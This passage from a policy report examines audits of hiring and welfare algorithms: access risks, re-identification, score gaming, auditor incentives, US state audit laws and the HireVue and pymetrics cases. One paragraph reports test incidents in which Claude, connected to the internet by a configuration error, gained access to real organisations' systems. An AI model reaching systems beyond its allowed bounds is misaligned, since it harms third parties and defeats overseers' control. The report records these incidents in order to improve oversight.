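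Other defences would hardly affect a hiring audit. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), these methods include restricting access to Claude's written reasoning. An auditor can measure a gap in interview rates without seeing that reasoning. In Karvonen and Marks' tests, the written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

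### How much risk does an auditor add?

White-box access to a frontier model is a bigger concern, because security at OpenAI and Anthropic is already weaker than it should be. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarizes a Financial Times report that assessments put both companies at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Their defences may stop ordinary criminals but perhaps not a capable foreign government. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022.

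Some simple arithmetic shows how much a few auditors might add. Suppose each person with access to the weights has the same small chance $p$ of leaking them in a given year. With $n$ such people, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1% and 50 employees have access, the chance is 4.9%. Adding three auditors raises it to 5.2%. At a vendor where only two engineers have access, the same three auditors would raise it from 0.2% to 0.5%. The relative increase is much larger for the small vendor, although its model is probably worth far less to a thief.

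Theft or leaks could be more or less likely through an auditor than through an employee. Auditors usually have access for only a few weeks, and rivals have more to gain from hiring a company's engineers than its auditors. But each auditing firm brings its own computers and staff, and a hacker who cannot get into the developer's systems may try the auditor's instead.

Giving outsiders access to a model can lead to leaks, as happened at Anthropic in April 2026. The company had limited its Mythos model to about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that members of a private chat group gained access the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies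 probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. The group could use the model but is not known to have taken its weights. Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

The intruder worked for a contractor, but an auditing firm with its own login could create the same weakness. Auditors who need the model's weights should therefore work inside the developer's systems or an enclave, and their accounts should expire when the audit ends. Few hiring audits need the weights of a frontier model.

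### Exposing applicants and claimants

Records access is often riskier for the people in the records than white-box access is for the vendor. If somebody steals a hiring model, the vendor can sue and build a better one. A welfare claimant whose records leak cannot make their medical history or a caseworker's opinion of them private again. The vendor can also negotiate the terms of access, while claimants are usually not consulted.

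Removing names does not make such records anonymous. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated that 15 demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset (*Estimating the Success of Re-identifications in Incomplete Datasets Using Generative Models*, 2019). Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs per person.

De-identification therefore also means making the remaining details less exact. Take the 2,404 applicants for an average pymetrics position, and suppose their file gives year of birth (40 possible years), sex and one of 100 postcodes. That makes 8,000 combinations. If applicants are equally likely to have any of them, the chance that no one else shares a given applicant's combination is

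$$\left(1-\frac{1}{8000}\right)^{2403} \approx 0.74$$

About three-quarters of the applicants would be unique, and a neighbour who knew the age of one of them could find that person's score. With five age bands and four regions, there are only 40 combinations, each shared by about 60 applicants.

Making the data less exact can also ruin the audit. An age band of 35 to 45 would be useless for testing a claim of discrimination against people over 40. Bommasani and colleagues needed to follow each applicant from employer to employer, which makes people easier to recognise because few apply for the same ten jobs. Free text makes them easier still to recognise, since a résumé without a name can still list a school, three employers and a prize. An auditor who needs real résumés should therefore read them in a secure room or run a program on them without seeing them.

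Withholding figures for small groups protects the people in them, but it also hides discrimination against them. If six Indigenous people apply each year, a rule that withholds results for groups smaller than ten would always hide theirs. Combining two years would give a group of 12, which is large enough to publish. Adding random noise doesn't help much with groups this small, because an error of five people changes the selection rate by one percentage point in a group of 500 but by 50 points in a group of ten.

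Requiring records to stay in the enclave gives the most protection, because a lost laptop or careless email then exposes none of them. The rule is less convenient for the auditor, and other researchers who want to check the work have to apply for access to the same enclave.

White-box access can also expose personal data. Large language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, so a vendor that trained one on real résumés would have to treat the model itself as confidential. A classifier with a few dozen weights reveals far less about any one person.

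Organisations that hold the data can expose it through their own carelessness. Rotterdam accidentally sent journalists the individual records it had refused to release. In 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, used the password "123456" to get into a system built by the vendor Paradox.ai that McDonald's restaurants used to recruit staff. They could have reached up to 64 million applicant records. Copying those records to another firm for an audit would have created a second target. Running the audit on the vendor's server would have avoided that, but security would still have depended on the vendor's password.

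### Helping people game the score

Welfare agencies often say that disclosure would help fraudsters, as Sweden's did when it refused to release its code. They are surely right in some cases. If an agency never checks claims below €500, and fraudsters learn this, they will claim €499. US law lets the federal tax agency keep secret its standards for choosing which returns to audit if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

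*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models gaming mathematically. An institution publishes its rule, and each person then changes their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose everyone who scores at least 60 receives a €1,000 grant, and faking each extra point costs €100. Anyone with a true score of at least 50 can reach 60 without losing money. If the institution expects this, it can raise the cut-off to 70. Someone with a true score of 60 can then break even by faking ten points, while someone with 59 would have to spend €1,100, which is more than the grant is worth.

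The grants now go to the right people again, but honest applicants with true scores from 60 to 69 have to fake points to get the grants they deserve, and some may be unable to. If poorer applicants cannot pay for advice and each point therefore costs them €200, they can afford only five points, and those with true scores of 60 to 64 lose the grant. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) analyze this kind of inequality in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*.

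Keeping a rule secret to prevent gaming does not always make it more accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models people who do not know the rule and try to infer it from other people's results. Some guess wrong and change the wrong things, which can make the classifier less accurate than if the institution had published the rule. The result is theoretical and holds only under certain conditions.

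Field evidence supports part of the agencies' argument. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could get social benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a suspicious number of households began scoring just on the eligible side of the cut-off at about the time that local officials received the formula. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were helping voters qualify. The risk came from officials who had votes to gain and helped produce the scores, so auditors who cannot alter scores would not have the same opportunity.

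Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran a field experiment in Kenya for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to various scoring rules. Participants changed their behaviour when this earned them more. Rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change worked better than conventional ones. An agency worried about gaming can therefore give less weight to information that people can easily fake, instead of relying on secrecy alone.

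### Which features can people game?

Many of the features that welfare models use are hard to game. A claimant in Rotterdam could not make themselves older to lower their score. They could learn better Dutch, but that would be a real improvement and hardly fraud. In France, a parent could avoid a risk factor by giving up the allowance for a disabled child, but few people would give up money they are entitled to just to avoid a check.

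The main risk of gaming comes from unverified facts that claimants report themselves and from fixed thresholds, like the €500 in the example. In Rotterdam, a claimant who knew which of the caseworkers' impressions counted might have tried to influence them. An agency could assess each feature and keep confidential only those that claimants could game. It could also check some claims at random, so that no claimant could be sure of avoiding a check. In Sweden, random checks also provided the comparison that later revealed the bias.

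Hiring models are probably easier to game. Applicants already copy keywords from job advertisements into their résumés, and would choose more effective ones if they knew how the model weighted them. Practising for a game that measures reaction time could raise someone's score without making them better at the job, though the vendor would have little reason to object to practice that did improve their work.

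None of this justifies keeping auditors out. The people a model judges can game it only if they learn its rule, and showing the rule to an auditor who has promised to keep it secret does not reveal it to them. The auditor's published results would help them very little, since a claimant who learns that the model flags women 1.7 times as often as men cannot use that figure to avoid a check. An agency can also publish the details of a model it has replaced, as long as the new one does not rely on the same indicators.

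The French agency CNAF published its new model's code in January 2026, so the objection that publishing code helps fraudsters evade a model can be tested there. If fraudsters are using the code, checks on the cases the model selects should find fewer errors over time, while random checks find as many as before. CNAF could let an outsider make that comparison.

### Careless and dishonest auditors

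Vetted researchers have leaked a model at least once. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, who could download them to their own computers. Within about a week somebody posted them publicly, and Meta could not get them back. A rule against downloads probably would have prevented the leak.

There is no well-known case of an auditor testing a closed model on its owner's systems and then leaking it. This is limited evidence that such access is safe, because outside evaluators have had little chance to leak the weights of these models. A small hiring vendor might also never discover a leak, or might choose not to announce it.

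Other fields have longer records of giving outsiders access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who try to break into a company's systems to find weaknesses. But Scott London, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG, gave a friend inside information about audit clients to trade on, and was sentenced to 14 months in prison in 2014. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits that its regulator planned to inspect. The lists came from people who had worked for the regulator, so a mandate that gives access only to officials would not remove the risk.

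Academics have misused personal data as well. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a quiz app and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan had obtained the data as an app developer, without the vetting a research access law would require, and Facebook had no practical way to control it afterwards.

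These cases are few compared with the many thousands of financial audits each year, though there are surely more leaks than the known ones. London and the KPMG staff had something to gain from the information, and in the LLaMA and Facebook cases the material had already left its owner's control. Conflict-of-interest rules and criminal penalties help when people could gain from the information, and keeping the material in an enclave helps its owner keep control of it.

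Carelessness is harder to deter because nobody intends it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error connected Claude to the internet and Claude gained access to real organizations' systems. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with the partner for the first three incidents it disclosed.

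If test applications from a hiring audit entered the live system, they might push real applicants below the cut-off or waste a recruiter's time. The auditor should work on a separate copy of the product and be unable to change real records, and both sides should check the set-up before the first test.

### Risks and safeguards by type of access

The ratings assume that the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement.

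| Type of access | Copying | Personal data | Gaming | Misuse or carelessness | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Low for the model, higher for the training method | Low | Low, unless someone publishes indicators still in use | A reader takes know-how to a rival | Show each auditor only what the task requires |
| Records of past decisions | Low, or moderate if they include exact scores | High | Low | Someone loses or sells the files | Keep de-identified records in an enclave and withhold results for small groups |
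| Black-box queries | Low for a frontier model, moderate for a small classifier | Low with invented applications | Low | Test applications enter the live system | A separate copy of the product and a quota that fits the test |
| Grey-box queries | Moderate, because extra signals reveal more of the design | Low with invented applications | Low | Someone passes on internal signals | Return only the signals the test needs |
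| White-box access in an enclave | Low while the weights stay inside | Low for a small classifier, higher if the model has memorised records | Low | The auditor remembers parts of the design | Ban exports, log activity and check results before release |
| A downloaded copy of the model | High | Depends on what the model has memorised | High if the copy spreads | One leak is permanent | Use an enclave instead |

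## Who may audit, who pays and what may be published?

Secure access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to report what the vendor wants to hear. In most audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and decides who reads the report. An experiment in India tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the factory's pollution and reports to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit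 of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They picked about half the factories at random and made four changes for them:

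1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

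Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just under it. The new system cut false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better firms. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut theirs the most.

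### Would it work for hiring models?

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites this experiment in arguing that AI companies should ideally not choose or pay their auditors, but Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. They also tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. Spot checks, for example, would do less if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

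The effect on honesty seems likely to be similar in New York, because its auditors face much the same incentives as Gujarat's did. An impact ratio is also easier to recheck than a pollution reading. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but two honest auditors who run the same calculation on the same records should get the same ratio. If a regulator rechecked a random 20% of audits, an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one of those rechecked ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). An auditor's opinion about what caused a disparity would be harder to recheck, since two honest experts might disagree.

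The effect on pollution may not carry over as well to hiring audits. Gujarat's regulator can close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it saves its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. New York sets no minimum impact ratio, so the public would learn more about an employer from more honest audits, but the employer might not change its behaviour.

Random assignment also requires a supply of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and all of them measured the same pollutants by standard methods. An auditor who can test a language model may know little about games that measure reaction time, so a regulator might have to draw from a short list for each type of tool. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) says that having a public body appoint private auditors would reduce conflicts of interest but could cause delays, and that private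 auditors may get less access than a public body would. A mandate could solve this access problem by giving appointed auditors the regulator's own right to see the records. It would also need to stop auditors from selling other services to the vendors they audit.

Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the central fund themselves, so they did not test whether companies would pay into one. A fund for hiring audits could charge vendors for each application they screen. Suppose ten vendors each need one €50,000 audit and together screen 5 million applications a year. A charge of ten cents per application would cover the cost. A vendor with 50,000 applications would pay €5,000, and one with 2 million would pay €200,000. This would spare small vendors the full cost of an audit, though the largest vendors would surely object to paying several times what their own audits cost.

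### Experts chosen by workers

The company can also pay while the people affected choose the expert. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) does this for companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. A platform must consult workers' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them, such as whether to suspend their accounts. The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice if they need one to examine the system and form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs, as long as they are proportionate. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

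An expert chosen this way doesn't have to please the platform to get more work, but may want to please the union. That bias is more acceptable if the platform can respond to the expert's report and a regulator decides between them. The right to an expert is weaker than a right of access, because the directive does not list the records or tests the expert can demand.

Rejected job applicants would find this arrangement hard to use, since they rarely know one another and have no representatives. A union at the employer could choose an expert for them, but its members already have jobs there. The arrangement would suit welfare models better. Amsterdam, for example, already had a council of benefit recipients and advocates, and the city could have paid for an expert of the council's choice.

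### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. Neither requires anyone to have an audit.

SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", an official designation for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final law dropped the standards commission that earlier drafts had proposed. The framework is voluntary and the law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system had an audit, but the audit does not settle the case.

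The other law creates a public register of auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit" from January 2029. This is an audit of the controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must not check their own work, look for a job with the company during the audit, or have an interest in the company that would impair their judgement. Someone who worked on a system for the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

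These rules are sensible and more detailed than New York's definition of independence. But they resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, where auditors also needed certificates and could lose them. Both California laws still let a company choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, which prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

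Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections for audits of advanced general-purpose models. They want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could run the kind of spot checks that Gujarat used.

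### Which laws reach hiring models?

Illinois is the only US state that requires outside audits of AI developers, and its law, enacted in July 2026, is not about hiring (MLex, 2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the Illinois bill, SB 315, as the legislature passed it. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, with annual revenue above $500 million, must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see all the material reasonably needed for the audit, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. The audit covers the developer's plans for preventing catastrophes, so it would not show whether a hiring tool built on the developer's model treats applicants fairly.

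California came closer with AB 1018, which would require developers of automated systems used for "consequential decisions", including hiring, to contract with independent auditors. The auditors would get any available information they reasonably needed, and the public would get a summary. The bill was awaiting a state Senate vote in July 2026. In September, MLex still described audit requirements in California as a future prospect, which suggests the bill had not become law.

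| Measure | Does it require an audit? | Does it reach hiring models? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No | Yes, if a vendor volunteers |
| AB 1405 (California) | No, but it limits who can do some audits | Yes, if the audit is of controls needed to comply with state law |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year | No, only the largest general-purpose developers |
| AB 1018 (California, not law in September 2026) | Yes | Yes |

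AB 1405 would probably cover an audit of the steps a vendor takes to comply with California's employment discrimination law. A university team that only calculates selection rates probably would not have to register, but this is not certain, because the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person" and a researcher could end up judging whether a vendor's controls are good enough. A future mandate should explicitly exempt research.

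The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require outside audits of frontier developers, so it also would not cover an ordinary hiring vendor. MLex reported that it would override state laws on the same subject. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. The bill had not passed by early December.

### Do auditors need standards first?

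In a letter about AB 1405, California's bill to regulate AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly Committee, which quoted the letter. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, follow clear standards, face consequences for misconduct and owe a duty of confidentiality that protects trade secrets. BSA, a software trade association, told MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own system.

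Registration addresses part of this objection. A vendor will be able to look up an auditor's qualifications and methods, and an auditor who breaks the rules risks losing the right to do covered audits. AB 1405 does less about standards. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised ones "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so the requirement has little effect where no such standards exist.

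The final law does even less about confidentiality. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the version Newsom signed has no such rule. Accountants who audit AI systems have a duty of confidentiality under their professional code. Other auditors have one only if their contract includes it or the state agency adds a rule on professional conduct. This gap is odd, because a legal duty would not have burdened honest auditors and would have removed one of the vendors' better arguments against a mandate.

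The lack of standards is a weaker reason to delay audits of hiring models than audits of frontier models. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk that an advanced model will escape human control, but auditors have a standard formula for an impact ratio. A regulator can answer the remaining questions, such as how to treat applicants of unknown race, in a few pages. Waiting would also keep auditors scarce, because few people will train for the work until companies have to hire them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

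### An audit the vendor announced

A good audit may still mislead the public if the vendor controls what people hear about it. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software that scores recorded interviews and games, announced the results of an audit by Cathy O'Neil's company, ORCAA. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had examined a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates, which HireVue called "a representative use case". ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), however, warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. To its credit, ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult case, but the audit did not cover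 the assessments HireVue customises for each client.

The announcement also left out the less flattering findings. HireVue's software sent about 5% of videos to a person to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the software passed to a human reviewer. After the audit, HireVue had the algorithm score these answers too, and the difference in review rates disappeared. The report does not show whether more or fewer of these candidates then reached an interview.

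Outsiders could not have worked that out, because ORCAA's report gives no selection rate or impact ratio for any group. It describes interviews with people affected by the software, a review of HireVue's documents and a list of planned fixes. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes it had made. Readers who wanted to compare the report with the announcement had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

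HireVue was still more open than most vendors. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) found that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports. When audits are voluntary, many never start. O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turned her down because their lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they could not fix.

HireVue also announced that it would keep working with ORCAA to improve its products. Whatever ORCAA's own standards, an auditor who expects more work from a client has a reason to go easy on it. O'Neil herself argued in 2024 that auditors should not take part in repairs. AB 1405 would similarly bar a registered auditor from auditing a fix that the auditor had largely designed.

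### The pymetrics agreement

Pymetrics gave up much more control when it shared its records with academics. Bommasani and colleagues published the full agreement with their paper, so a legislature could use it as a first draft. The agreement's main terms are below, with the changes a mandate would need.

| Subject | What the agreement provides | What a mandate would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The university can use the data only for the agreed project | A way to approve follow-up questions without the vendor's consent |
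| Security | Encrypted devices, a list of everyone with access and a log of their access | The regulator's right to inspect the log |
| Onward transfer | None without the company's written consent | Access for a second team that wants to check the results |
| Deletion | Within 24 hours of the end of the term | A sealed copy that the regulator can reopen |
| Confidentiality | Five years after the agreement ends, for written information marked as confidential | A quick ruling when the parties disagree about what is confidential |
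| Publication | The company sees a draft 30 days early and can remove only its confidential information | A rule that group selection rates are never confidential |
| Data quality | The company provides the data "as is" | A signed statement that the records are complete, with penalties if it is false |
| Liability | The university covers the company's losses from claims over its use of the data | A limit to losses that the researchers cause by breaking the rules |
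| Ending the agreement | Either side can end it with 30 days' notice | No right for the vendor to end access |

The publication clause strikes a good balance. If the researchers planned to publish negative findings, pymetrics could start fixing the problem during the 30-day review and have the publication describe its efforts. The company could ask for up to 30 more days if it needed to apply for a patent. It had to let the researchers disclose enough about the data to report their results completely and accurately. Neither side could use the other's name in publicity without consent, so pymetrics would have needed the researchers' agreement to promote the study as HireVue promoted its audit.

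The right to end the agreement is its biggest weakness as a model for a law. A vendor that disliked a draft could give notice the day it arrived. The researchers could still publish, but they would soon lose the data and be unable to answer a reviewer's question or a challenge from the vendor. Pymetrics did not do this, but the agreement still required the researchers to delete the data almost six months before they presented their paper in June 2026. If Harver, which now owns pymetrics, disputed a figure, the researchers could no longer rerun the calculation. A sealed copy in an enclave would allow a recheck without leaving applicants' records on a university's computers.

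The "as is" clause matters more under a mandate than it did here. Pymetrics had chosen to take part and had little reason to hand over bad data, but a vendor forced to give access after resisting it might leave out its worst positions. The liability clause would also exclude many people, because a small nonprofit or a freelance journalist probably can't promise to cover a company's losses the way a large university can.

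Some terms would need to change in the vendor's favour. Five years of confidentiality is enough for most business information, but a training method could stay valuable for longer, and a researcher free to publish it in year six could destroy the trade secret. The duty of confidentiality should last as long as the information remains secret. Vendors should also be able to object to a researcher who works for a competitor, but a regulator should make the final choice, as under the Digital Services Act, so that vendors cannot reject anyone likely to criticise them.

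Anthropic has proposed a similar publication rule for audits of frontier models, and the Assembly Committee quotes the proposal. Evaluators would have to protect confidential details, such as a model's architecture, but could publish almost anything else, including complaints about how the developer treated them. That freedom would be just as useful in hiring audits. An auditor who waited three months to get half the records could tell the public, whereas AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe gaps in access only in a report to the company that caused them.

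Researchers may not get another voluntary agreement like the one with pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could discourage other vendors from sharing data, and ask legislators to consider making researcher access mandatory.
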